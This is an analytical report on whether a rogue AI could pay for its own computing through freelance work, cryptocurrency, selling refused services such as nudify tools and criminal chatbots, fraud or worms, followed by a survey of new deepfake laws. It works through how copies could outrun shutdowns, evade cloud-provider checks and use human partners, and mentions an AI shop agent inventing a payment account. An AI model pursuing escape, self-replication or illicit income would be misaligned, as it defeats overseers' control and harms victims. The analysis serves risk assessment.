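The eight-card H200 server that can hold the 8-bit version of GLM-5.3 costs about $17,500 a month at the $3 an hour per card assumed earlier. It would cost about $11,700 a month at $2 an hour per card and about $23,400 at $4.

With the model's weights loaded, the cards have about 385 gigabytes of memory left for the text it is processing. A smaller model such as Gemma 4 31B fits on one card, even without compression.

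An escaped model could cost much more to run than a released open-weight one. Developers of the strongest closed models generally don't publish how large those models are. If one had 10 trillion parameters, it would take up 5,000 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and need five of these servers. The last column of the table shows how many $200 freelance jobs would cover each bill.

| What the agent runs on | Cost per month | $200 jobs needed |
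|---|---|---|
| Hosted model at $1 an hour | $730 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, one H200 | $2,190 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3, mostly 4-bit, four H200s | $8,760 | 44 |
| GLM-5.3, 8-bit, eight H200s | $17,520 | 88 |
| Hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, 40 H200s | $87,600 | 438 |

The $1-an-hour figure comes from the Chinese company MiniMax, which gave it as the approximate cost of running its M2.5 model in some configurations. Qu and colleagues cite it as a sign that costs are falling quickly.

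The eight-card server looks expensive next to that, but it can do many jobs at once. If it handles 32 requests at a time, running 32 agents costs about $550 a month each, though the owner then has to find enough work for all of them.

### What agents can earn from freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is the most useful test of whether agents could do this work. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 paid jobs that freelancers on Upwork had already done. The jobs range from logos and sound effects to architectural plans. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an average price of $632.60 per job and a median of $200. Experts compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

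The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the jobs in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, followed by a model with 21.3%, according to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026).

Multiplying each success rate by the average price gives a rough expected income per attempt, which can be compared with the most the testers let an agent spend on a job. This assumes that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive jobs.

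| Date | Best agent | Work accepted | Expected income per job | Spending limit per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 | $150, if unchanged |

Until this autumn, an agent that spent up to the limit would have lost money on the average job. Fable 5.2, with a $150 limit, would make a profit of $111. But the median job pays $200, and Fable 5.2's expected income from it is $83, so it would lose $67. It would break even on jobs that pay about $363. Its real costs would be lower, because the testers set the limits high enough for most jobs to finish within them.

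These sums leave out most of what makes freelancing difficult. The testers gave each agent a job and all the files, and excluded work that involves dealing with clients. A rogue AI would have to find customers, persuade them to hire it, and get paid. It would also disappoint nearly six in ten of them, and would soon have terrible reviews.

An AI agent might not gain much from checking its own work before sending it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for these jobs and calibrated it on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human experts passed 6.25%. An agent that overrated its own work to a similar degree would send out a lot of failures.

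The prices are a problem too, since they come from jobs that people did. Customers who can get a logo from an AI service for almost nothing have no reason to pay a rogue AI $200 for one. *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Upwork's management told investors AI was reducing business in contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the first quarter, but the average income from each fell by 13%. So the jobs that agents do best may lose their value as agents become able to do them.

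A rogue AI may also have to use a weaker model. Fable 5.2 is closed, so an agent can only rent it from Anthropic or a reseller, unless someone steals the weights. If open-weight models trail by about half a year on freelance work, as they do on hacking, an agent that runs its own model would do no better than the leading agents did in the spring or summer, when their success rates were between 4% and 16%. This estimate is rough because nobody measured the lag on these jobs.

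Low success rates matter less when computing is cheap. If 32 agents share the eight-card server and each spends a full day on a job, an attempt costs about $18. At an average price of $633 a job, they would need to succeed only about 3% of the time to cover the server's rent. But at that success rate, finding customers would be harder than paying for computers, because the agents would need more than 970 jobs a month and would leave nearly all of those customers unhappy.

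Models also look less capable in tests of ordinary office work than on the freelance index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Agents that run businesses

An agent could also run its own business. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude let staff talk it into discounts, sold some goods below cost, and at one point told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Later that year, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money, though Anthropic still supplied the premises, the starting funds and most of the customers.

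Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shop, had already tried a simulated version, in which each model started with $500 and ran a vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, but every model failed in some runs, for instance because it misunderstood when a delivery would arrive and never recovered. A rogue AI could lose its server after one such failure. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model would fail.

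A more recent trial shows how much better agents have become at planning a business. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an article in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes how its writer told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about park and water projects before cities invite bids. It read public agendas from 201 local governments, produced the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan with prices. The article reports no sales. Even if the business met its target, $20,000 would pay for two $1-an-hour agents for a year, or for the eight-card server for little more than a month.

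Qu and colleagues also cite a LinkedIn post by a man who said his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, a week of computing would cost $168, slightly less than the agent reportedly earned. But this is one person's claim about one week, and the websites that paid him could change their rules at any time.

### Cryptocurrency

An AI has no passport, so it can't open a bank account. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that even a shell company needs a human director or owner. But a cryptocurrency wallet needs only a pair of cryptographic keys, which any program can generate. Xu also notes that card companies charge a minimum of about 30 cents per payment, far too much for an agent buying a single answer from another model for a tenth of a cent.

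Some companies that sell access to models or rent out servers already accept cryptocurrency. A payment standard called x402 lets a website charge an agent for each request in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. An agent that earned and spent only cryptocurrency might therefore never need a bank.

The most famous agent with a wallet is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account. Its wallet contained GOAT, a "memecoin", or joke currency whose price depends almost entirely on attention. After people told the chatbot about GOAT, it began promoting the coin, and its holdings rose to more than $1 million, according to Marino and Juels. If the holdings could be sold at that value, they would cover almost five years' rent for the eight-card server.

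Truth Terminal is weak evidence that an agent could support itself. It became rich because a coin it already held rose in price, and selling a large amount of a memecoin tends to push the price down. Qu and colleagues consider it only a partial example of an independent agent. They add that most such agents have a single source of income, usually issuing memecoins, and that a change in one platform's rules could end that income.

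Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency makes a harmful agent harder to stop, because no bank can freeze its account or reverse its payments. They overstate this a little, since Tether, the company behind the stablecoin that Haotian AI's customers use, can freeze coins at a particular address and has done so for the police. As Marino and Juels acknowledge, governments can also impose identity checks on exchanges and other businesses that turn cryptocurrency into money or goods, though some exchanges enforce them badly.

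### Copies and shutdowns

A self-funded agent on one server is still easy to stop once someone finds it. For it to survive at the third level, new copies must also appear faster than people shut down old ones.

Suppose each copy starts another every two months on average and lasts for three. The number of copies then doubles about every four months. But chance matters a great deal while there are few copies. If copies succeed and fail independently, the probability that a single agent's line dies out is the shutdown rate divided by the copying rate, which here is two thirds. If the AI starts with ten copies, the probability that all their lines die out is below 2%. The risk would be higher if one discovery exposed many copies together, for example because they all paid from linked wallets.

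The two conditions also depend on each other. An agent that only breaks even can't afford to copy itself, so it disappears at the first successful shutdown. An agent on an eight-card server with a monthly surplus of $2,000 needs almost nine months to save the first month's rent on another server, and each copy would have to last longer than that on average for the number of copies to grow. With the same surplus, an agent that costs $730 a month could pay for a copy in about 11 days. The cheaper agent spreads much faster, but it relies on a company that hosts the model and could cut off every copy.

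Early AI agents did poorly on tests of the skills this would require. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, including setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open-weight model on a rented server. The agents finished only the easiest ones. One agent was supposed to trick a student, who had consented to the test, into giving up a password, but it researched a different person with the same name. The researchers thought even the tasks the agents failed were considerably easier than replicating in the real world.

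By 2025, models had most of the separate skills needed to fund and run themselves. AISI's RepliBench tests covered 20 kinds of task, including getting money and computing, copying weights, and staying active on a new machine. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and in nine on the hardest versions. Models could rent servers from cloud companies and copy weights past simple security, but had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. AISI simulated many of the services involved, and completing each step separately is easier than completing them all in order with real money. Today's models are far more capable, so these results are better read as a minimum.

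### Could the companies that rent out computers stop it?

Paid computing may be easier to police than crime. A fraudster can pick victims anywhere in the world, and most of them never learn who he is. Renting a server means dealing with a company that has an address, keeps records and obeys court orders. The AI also has to pay every month, which gives the company repeated chances to notice something odd, and running more agents leaves more traces.

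Start-ups, universities and hobbyists rent single eight-card servers all the time, so a rogue AI that rented one and did freelance work would be hard to tell apart from them. Some rental companies ask for very little identification. Stricter checks would help, but the AI could pay a person to rent the server under their own name, or the developer who released it could have set up the account before leaving.

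An AI might also avoid paying by using stolen cloud logins. It wouldn't have to meet the self-funding condition while its access lasted, but it would have to keep finding new logins as victims cancelled the old ones.

Qu and colleagues conclude that control by cloud companies and governments affects how common such agents become, but can't prevent them altogether. That seems right for a few agents on small rentals, but much less convincing for a large population. Renting a thousand eight-card servers would cost about $17.5 million a month, and the companies would find a customer that large much harder to overlook, even if it used many accounts.

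## Would selling refused services be a good business for such an AI?

Selling refused services could plausibly pay for one rented server, but a rogue AI would struggle to grow on the income. The markets researchers have measured are small, and human sellers and free local models already serve them. An AI good enough to win customers there could probably make more money by defrauding people directly.

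### The argument step by step

The argument that refused demand could fund a rogue AI has four steps:

1. Reputable services refuse some requests, which keeps their owners out of those markets.
2. The unmet demand lets a seller charge more than the service costs to run.
3. An AI without safeguards can supply what the customers want.
4. The customers pay in cryptocurrency and don't ask who the seller is, so the AI needs no legal identity.

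There is good evidence that refusals keep reputable firms out of the markets for fake nudes and for help with crime. Erotic chat is a partial exception because some reputable services have no general ban on it, so a rogue AI would face lawful competitors.

Customers are also willing to pay strangers in cryptocurrency. WormGPT's buyers did so in 2023, and the 404 Media reporter paid Haotian AI in Tether although he knew its staff only through Telegram.

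Whether a sale makes money depends on the product. Nudify sites charge an average of 64 cents for a fake nude. If a graphics card that rents for $3 an hour takes ten seconds to make one, the computing costs less than a cent. Criminal chatbots that need a large model have much thinner margins.

An AI could supply these services, since people already make fake images and erotic role-play with open-weight models. An agent trained to refuse such requests could run a separate uncensored model for its customers, if it were willing to. Qu and colleagues expect good safety training to make an agent less likely to choose illegal work that pays better, though they don't think training can rule it out.

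By mid-2026, an AI agent would have found it easier to build the product than to keep the business secret. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work by themselves, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents could recreate complex programs that would take a person weeks, but were significantly weaker at tasks that call for strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

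The argument also assumes that customers would buy from the AI instead of from existing sellers. This assumption is conjecture, and most of the objections concern it.

### Who has made the argument, and who disputes it

Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent built to maximise revenue may discover that illicit or grey-market work pays much better than lawful work, even if its developer never intended that. An agent released for a harmless purpose could then drift into crime by repeating whatever earned the most. They don't estimate what an agent would earn this way, and their real examples are of people using language models for spam, phishing and other deception.

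*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is a fictional story in which rogue AIs spread from mid-2026. About 70% of them exist to earn money, legally or illegally, and most of these send some of it to the people who launched them. Someone opens a dark-web marketplace where customers can hire rogue AIs as freelancers. The story describes how the business might work, but its proportions are guesses.

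The best evidence against the argument is Hughes, Collier and Thomas's *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026). They collected 97,895 AI-related threads posted on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and read more than 3,000 of them closely. Most of the discussion of criminal chatbots consisted of requests for free access, speculation, and complaints that the chatbots couldn't write working code without expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had used one successfully. Discussion of these products had been falling since early 2024.

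One seller seems to have agreed. People who said they had developed a well-known criminal chatbot announced that they were leaving the market and complained about their media coverage. They wrote that their product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results or better by other means.

Hughes and colleagues studied forums where ordinary offenders meet, and left out organised crime groups and governments. People who profit from a tool may also keep quiet about it. But sellers have good reason to advertise a success, and the researchers would have expected to find far more evidence if the tools had been working. The study provides much less evidence about people who buy nudify pictures or face-swaps, who spend more money than buyers of criminal chatbots.

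### What the sales would pay for

The leaked chatbot's estimated $4,000 to $10,000 a month and WormGPT's $6,000 both fall well short of the $17,500 rent for an eight-card server running the 8-bit version of GLM-5.3.

The outcome depends heavily on the number of customers, the price and the model. In the table, 200 customers is the size of the leaked service, and 1,000 is roughly the number Group-IB counted across at least three sellers in January 2026. The $35 price is the middle of the standard range, and $300 is what Xanthorox charged.

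| Model and monthly rent | Customers | Monthly price | Revenue | Left after rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, $2,190 | 200 | $35 | $7,000 | $4,810 |
| GLM-5.3, 8-bit, $17,520 | 200 | $35 | $7,000 | –$10,520 |
| GLM-5.3, 8-bit, $17,520 | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 | –$7,520 |
| GLM-5.3, 8-bit, $17,520 | 1,000 | $35 | $35,000 | $17,480 |
| GLM-5.3, 8-bit, $17,520 | 200 | $300 | $60,000 | $42,480 |
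| Escaped model with 10 trillion parameters, $87,600 | 200 | $300 | $60,000 | –$27,600 |
| Escaped model with 10 trillion parameters, $87,600 | 1,000 | $300 | $300,000 | $212,400 |

A small model would make a profit with only about 200 customers, as many as the leaked service had, but it may not be capable enough to run the business. GLM-5.3 would need about 500 customers paying $35 each to make a profit.

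The table leaves out advertising, payment fees, refunds and the computing the agent uses to manage the shop. Its figures are also based on customers who only chat. One long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so a customer who ordered something similar would cost more to serve than a $35 subscription brings in.

Nudify sites and face-swap sellers earn more. A rough estimate for Indicator's ten leading nudify sites is $10,000 to $100,000 a month each. An image model fits on one rented graphics card, but an agent that used GLM-5.3 to manage the site would have to pay to run that too. If half of revenue went to affiliates, the agent would need about $39,400 in sales a month to cover these costs, or nearly 4,000 purchases at $10 each.

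Haotian AI's revenue of about $130,000 a month would cover more than seven eight-card servers. Its customers run the software on their own computers, so the company doesn't pay for that computing. Much of what it sells is help from its technicians, and an AI could do at least the remote part of that work.

### From one server to many

To outlast shutdowns, an AI has to earn more than its rent.

Suppose each copy runs on an eight-card server and lasts three months. To replace itself once, it has to save one month's rent ($17,520) over those three months, or $5,840 a month. To cover that and its own rent, it would need revenue of $23,360 a month, or about 670 customers at $35. This would just keep the number of copies steady, provided each replacement found customers immediately.

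Growth is harder because a second copy of the AI doesn't bring a second set of customers. If both copies sell the same chatbot on the same forums, they compete with each other. The size of the market therefore limits how many copies sales can support, however well each one runs its business.

| Market, if copies of the AI took all of it | Monthly revenue | Eight-card servers it could rent |
|---|---|---|
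| Criminal chatbots in Group-IB's count, if every user paid the top price | $200,000 | 11 |
| Indicator's ten nudify sites, if 1% of visits led to a $10 purchase | $1 million | 57 |
| AI sellers on Huione and similar markets, 2024 | $1.5 million | 85 |
| All scam technology on Huione, 2024 | $31 million | About 1,800 |

These counts are generous, since no seller takes a whole market and rent isn't the only cost. They may still be too low, because researchers miss some sales and a better product could attract new customers. Only the money in the last row would support a large population, and most of it was spent on things other than AI.

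Hughes and colleagues expect similar limits on automated crime. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, anyone can buy software that does most of a criminal gang's work. They predict that its users would immediately compete for the same hijacked computers, hosting and customers, and that faster automation would make this conflict worse.

### Free models and human rivals

Local models, free chatbots and the volunteers on 4chan limit what any seller can charge. A rogue AI that sold the same output would be charging only for convenience.

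Such an AI would have one advantage over human sellers, because it wouldn't need wages. Someone who earns $6,000 a month from a chatbot has to live on what remains after costs, while an AI could cut its prices until they just covered the computing. The advantage is limited because people who run the same open-weight model pay the same for computing, and many sell these services in their spare time, so they may not need the income to live on.

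The AI might do better by selling help as well as access. Hughes and colleagues describe how earlier cybercrime tools were hard to use, so a second market developed for help with setting them up, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to offer the tool and the help together as a service. Haotian AI works this way. An AI that answered every customer at any hour, in any language, could offer better support than a seller working alone. But a human seller could also use a chatbot for this, and reputable services would answer most customer questions about routine setup.

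### Buyers who expect to be cheated

Fear of fraud can stop a market from working even when honest sellers and willing buyers exist. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, a 2009 Microsoft Research paper by Herley and Florêncio, applies this idea to chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers and hacking tools. It starts from a model by the economist George Akerlof.

Suppose products' values to their sellers are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and each product is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer. Every product would sell if buyers could see its quality, but only sellers can. At a price of $60, sellers offer only products worth less than $60 to them, which are worth $30 on average, so buyers will pay at most $45. At $45, sellers of the better products leave, the average falls to $22.50, and buyers will pay at most $33.75. The same thing happens at every price,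 so nobody trades.

Real criminal markets don't collapse completely, but buyers pay less because some sellers will take the money and disappear. Herley and Florêncio compare this to a tax on every sale. Three of the ten criminal chatbots that Lin, Liao and colleagues paid for never arrived. A buyer who expected that rate of cheating would pay no more than $35 for a product worth $50. A rogue AI would be a new seller with no history, so it might have to accept even less.

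The AI could try to win trust as people do, with free trials, live demonstrations and the escrow that guarantee markets provide. It could also use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically. Marino and Juels note that a smart contract can guarantee payment for goods such as data once the seller delivers them. Neither party has to trust the other or a middleman. But the program has to be able to check the delivery, and it could confirm that a particular file had arrived much more easily than it could judge whether a face-swap would fool anyone.

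### A shop that police can find

A shop has to be easy enough for customers to find that the police can find it too. The police can also place an order and trace the payment. 404 Media bought from Haotian AI, and Chainalysis then traced the payment.

An AI has less to lose from being found than a person, because it can't be imprisoned. If the police seized its server, another copy could open a shop under a new name, perhaps within hours. But it would lose its reviews, its regular customers and possibly its wallet. Changing names often would make the AI harder to catch, but also more like the cheats buyers try to avoid. Human sellers face the same choice, but an AI trying to survive for years would face it many times.

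### Advertising and payment

The businesses with the largest revenues depend on other companies. Nudify sites rely on search engines, affiliates, sign-in services and card payments, and could lose access to any of them. The phone apps with the largest published revenue needed Apple's and Google's stores.

A rogue AI could do without some of this once its site was well known, since just over half of the visits to the busiest nudify sites are direct. A new site can't start that way, because people have to know an address before they can type it in. The AI would probably have to pay affiliates, who would also worry about being cheated.

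Mass email needs no advertising account but used to sell very little. Herley and Florêncio cite a study of a network of about 75,000 hijacked computers that sent 350 million messages over 26 days. The messages produced 28 sales totaling $2,731.88, which would rent an eight-card server for less than five days. A modern model would write more persuasive messages, but they would have to get past modern spam filters.

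Selling only for cryptocurrency avoids the card companies. Paying in cryptocurrency suits scammers, who already hold it, much better than someone who wants to spend $10 on a picture. A rogue AI that avoided banks would therefore rely more on criminal businesses as customers, and less on the larger number of ordinary people who buy sexual images.

### An AI with a lead

These objections weaken if the AI is much better than any model people can download. Customers couldn't get the same service from a model they ran themselves, human sellers couldn't copy it, and the AI could charge more. A demonstration would also reassure buyers, since a scammer couldn't fake a result that no other model could produce.

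A more capable model would have the greatest advantage in hacking. For fake images and role-play, small models are already good enough for many customers, so it would have little extra to sell. The best open-weight models trail closed ones on hacking by about half a year. If an escaped model kept its lead that long and had 1,000 customers paying $300 a month, it would make about $1.3 million after paying for the 40 cards in the table. Nobody has shown that so many customers would pay that price.

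The lead could also end much sooner. In Ånestrand's story, someone at a server rental company notices that an advanced AI is running on its machines, copies the AI's weights and sells access on the dark web instead of reporting it. Later, other copies of the AI are tricked into handing over their own weights. The story is fiction, but an AI on rented hardware usually does have to trust whoever controls the machine, and that person could steal its weights and compete with it.

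A model with such a lead would also have a better use for it than selling subscriptions. Herley and Florêncio make a similar argument about stolen card numbers, which security companies reported were selling for as little as 50 cents when the accounts held thousands of dollars. If the numbers had been that valuable, the sellers would have emptied the accounts themselves or found a partner to do it for a smaller cut than the buyers were getting. The paper concludes that criminals use open markets to sell goods that are easy to obtain and hard to turn into money, while organised gangs keep the valuable ones for themselves.

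By the same reasoning, an AI that could reliably break into companies would gain little from renting out that ability for $300 a month. It would sell the service only if customers had something it lacked, such as a way to collect and spend the proceeds.

### Freelance work, fraud and theft

Lawful freelance work has a much larger market, and the police have no reason to interfere with it. An open-weight model is estimated to succeed at 4% to 16% of jobs, and the average job pays $633, so an agent would have to attempt about 170 to 690 jobs a month to pay for the eight-card server. The criminal chatbot would need about 500 subscribers at $35 a month. It would have an advantage over freelancing in repeat income, because satisfied subscribers pay again the next month without the agent having to find new jobs.

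Fraud offers far more money than selling tools to fraudsters. The median scam that had not bought AI tools took in nearly $16,000 a month, which almost covers the eight-card server. For scams that had bought them, the median was about $147,000. Human scammers have to spend some of this money on staff or on keeping captives, but an AI could write to thousands of victims itself.

These medians cover only scams that Chainalysis identified, and attempts that earned nothing would leave no payments to trace. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to pig butchering in 2025, according to official figures. A rogue AI that took one ten-thousandth of that would have $60,000 a month, more than enough for three eight-card servers.

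But loss figures can be badly wrong. Herley and Florêncio estimated American phishing losses in 2007 at about $60 million, while another published estimate was $3.2 billion. The FBI's figure for pig butchering comes from victims' reports, so it omits losses that people never reported and may include losses that victims misremembered or misclassified.

Fraud has its own obstacles. A scam can take weeks, and the scammer has to judge correctly how suspicious the victim is. METR found that agents were weak at anticipating opponents. When victims complain, exchanges can freeze the money. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that avoids much of this work. Someone tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and it starts a pyramid scheme that a smart contract runs automatically. The authorities would find the scheme very hard to dismantle.

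An AI could also steal computing power instead of earning money to rent it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another) that uses an AI model to plan a different attack for each target. The model runs on the computers the worm has taken over, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra. The worm doesn't use a commercial AI service, so no provider can refuse its requests or close its account.

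The researchers say their results show that self-sustaining threats of this kind are no longer theoretical. They tested the worm on a closed network of 33 machines, according to the anonymous website Rogue AI Agent Tracker. Outside a laboratory, it would have to find enough machines with powerful graphics cards, and their owners would probably notice the load. Still, an AI that can spread this way doesn't need customers, advertising or a wallet, so the argument about refused demand would apply much less to it.

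### Human partners

A human partner could solve several of these problems. Someone with a passport can rent servers, open a bank account, accept card payments and buy advertising. Agents can already hire people through websites such as RentaHuman, which Qu and colleagues mention as a way for an agent to get physical work done. They imagine an AI drug trafficker that recruits people to distribute the drugs. Rogue AI Agent Tracker lists a more ordinary case, in which an AI agent managed a real café and hired its staff.

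Illicit businesses already pay people for the use of their names. One nudify site offered up to $5,000 a month for collecting customers' money. A rogue AI that paid one partner that much would need about 640 chatbot subscribers at $35 a month to cover both that payment and the eight-card server.

The partner could also rob the AI. An AI can't sue, and a partner who controls the bank account can keep the money. He might also tell the police about the AI in exchange for leniency. Herley and Florêncio argue that criminals form lasting gangs because dealing repeatedly with the same people is safer than dealing with strangers, and an AI would have the same reason to stay with a partner who had been honest so far. It could pay him in small amounts and keep its savings in a wallet he couldn't open.

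If a human partner holds the server account and can switch the AI off, the AI is no longer rogue, and the business is an ordinary criminal service that uses a very capable AI agent. Ånestrand counts AIs that pay their creators as rogue, but only because the creators can no longer control them. People who want to make money from refused services are better off keeping control. They can use the same models, collect all the profit and stop the agent when it attracts attention. AI agents are therefore more likely to enter these markets through human-run services than on their own.

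### Has it happened?

No publicly known rogue AI supports itself by selling refused services. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that fully independent agents did not yet exist, partly because of high costs.

Rogue AI Agent Tracker collects reports of agents gaining the abilities they would need to operate without people. As of June 2026, its best example of an agent funding itself was a set of AI-run radio stations that had bank accounts and tried to find sponsors. The site gave this four out of ten, the lowest score among the ten abilities it follows. Its list depends on what an anonymous editor found, so it could easily have missed a case.

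A single rogue AI that sold a chatbot could go unnoticed for a long time. Like a human seller, it would have a Telegram channel, a cryptocurrency address and a false name, and customers would have little reason to ask whether the seller was human. Researchers who buy these products usually try to find out which model answers the requests. To tell whether a person is in charge, they would need different evidence, such as who pays for the server and who can stop it.

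A large population of rogue AIs would be much harder to overlook. Ånestrand's story has about 100,000 of them by November 2026. Even at $730 a month each, the price of a cheap hosted model, they would spend $73 million a month on computing, nearly 50 times what AI sellers on Huione and similar markets took in during 2024. Nobody has reported customers or server rentals on anything like that scale.

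## What shrinks the market, and what only moves it?

When the best-known deepfake site closed, activity on three other sites went up. Measures that make a service harder to find, pay for or run probably deter casual customers, but researchers have rarely measured how many. The European and British bans on the tools themselves took effect only in 2026.

### What the new laws forbid

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act deals mainly with publication. Its criminal part bans "knowingly publishing" real or fake intimate images without consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Threatening to share them is also a crime.

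The other part of the Act applies to platforms, the websites and apps that mainly carry what their users post. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty, and fines can reach $53,088 per violation, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). A nudify site that sends the picture only to its customer would probably fall outside both parts, since it neither publishes the picture nor runs a forum. The customer breaks the law later, by posting the picture or threatening to post it.

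The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans the tools and has applied to them since 2 December. A company may not put an AI system on the market if its purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the company has no adequate safeguards. When negotiators reached a deal, The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* described a ban on tools whose primary purpose was undressing people. The final text is broader and could apply to a chatbot like Grok if its safeguards were poor enough.

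Businesses that deliberately use an AI system to make this material also break the EU rules. But the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so someone who makes a fake at home with a local model doesn't break the Act, though they may be breaking their country's criminal law.

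Britain has the strictest rules of the three. Since 29 June, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for generating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", so the offence could cover a small add-on for an image model as well as a website. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. Creating or requesting such an image of an adult was already an offence.

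| Law | Makers and sellers of tools | Users | Platforms and hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not directly | If they publish an image or threaten to | Platforms must remove images within 48 hours |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Yes, including general systems without adequate safeguards | Professional users who make the material on purpose | Not directly, though other EU rules cover them |
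| British criminal law | Yes | Yes, for creating or requesting an image | Hosts must promptly remove a tool once they know about it |

The British Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Another new offence covers AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. Such models were not previously illegal in Britain, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

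### Early signs of enforcement

The first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act was a 37-year-old man from Ohio who had used more than 120 AI platforms and models, according to Developments Today's *A federal anti-deepfake regime is moving from statute to platform enforcement*. The site was summarising another account, so the number may be wrong. If it is right, a conviction could slow him down far more than a ban by any one of those services, which would hardly have affected him.

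The effect of platforms' takedown duty is harder to judge. In September the FTC was still asking victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that missed the deadline. Even full compliance would do little on 4chan, because posts there disappear within days anyway.

The European Commission began with the companies that help people find the tools. On the first day of the ban, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudify apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For a large firm, fines under the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An anonymous operator outside Europe has much less reason to worry about a fine than Google does.

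Two months before the offence took effect, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted the nudify sites reachable from Britain. A repeat count would show whether operators had closed their sites or blocked British visitors, though many customers can get around a national block with a VPN, which hides their location.

### Suing the operators

A lawsuit can force an operator to pay or close if the plaintiff can identify who runs the site. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. His office later reported that ten had gone offline or were no longer accessible in California. Some of those ten may still be operating, since a site that blocks California can serve users elsewhere.

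Indicator's ten leading sites received 4% more visits in October 2025 than six months earlier. The suit may have removed some sites and sent their customers to the remaining ones, or it may have had little effect on visits. Comparing traffic to the 16 sites and their closest competitors before and after the suit would help show which explanation is right.

Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the nudify app CrushAI in June 2025 to keep it from advertising on Meta's platforms. Indicator's count of nudify advertisements on those platforms that year includes some from before the suit, so we can't tell from it whether the suit worked. The defendants in this suit and in Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 were abroad, which makes a judgment harder to enforce.

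### After MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In a notice, the operators said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that data loss had made it impossible to continue. They also said they would not relaunch, as quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). Given the timing, the coming law may have influenced the provider, but nobody has confirmed this.

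Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured what happened on 4chan and two sites they did not name. They compared each site's deepfake section with a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections, chosen because it had followed a similar path before the closure. They treated the later gap as the combined effect of the House vote and the closure. The table gives the average gap over the next 23 weeks.

| Site and section | Extra posts per week | Extra newly active contributors per week |
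|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |
| First unnamed site, deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Second unnamed site, AI-generated images | 103 | 11 |

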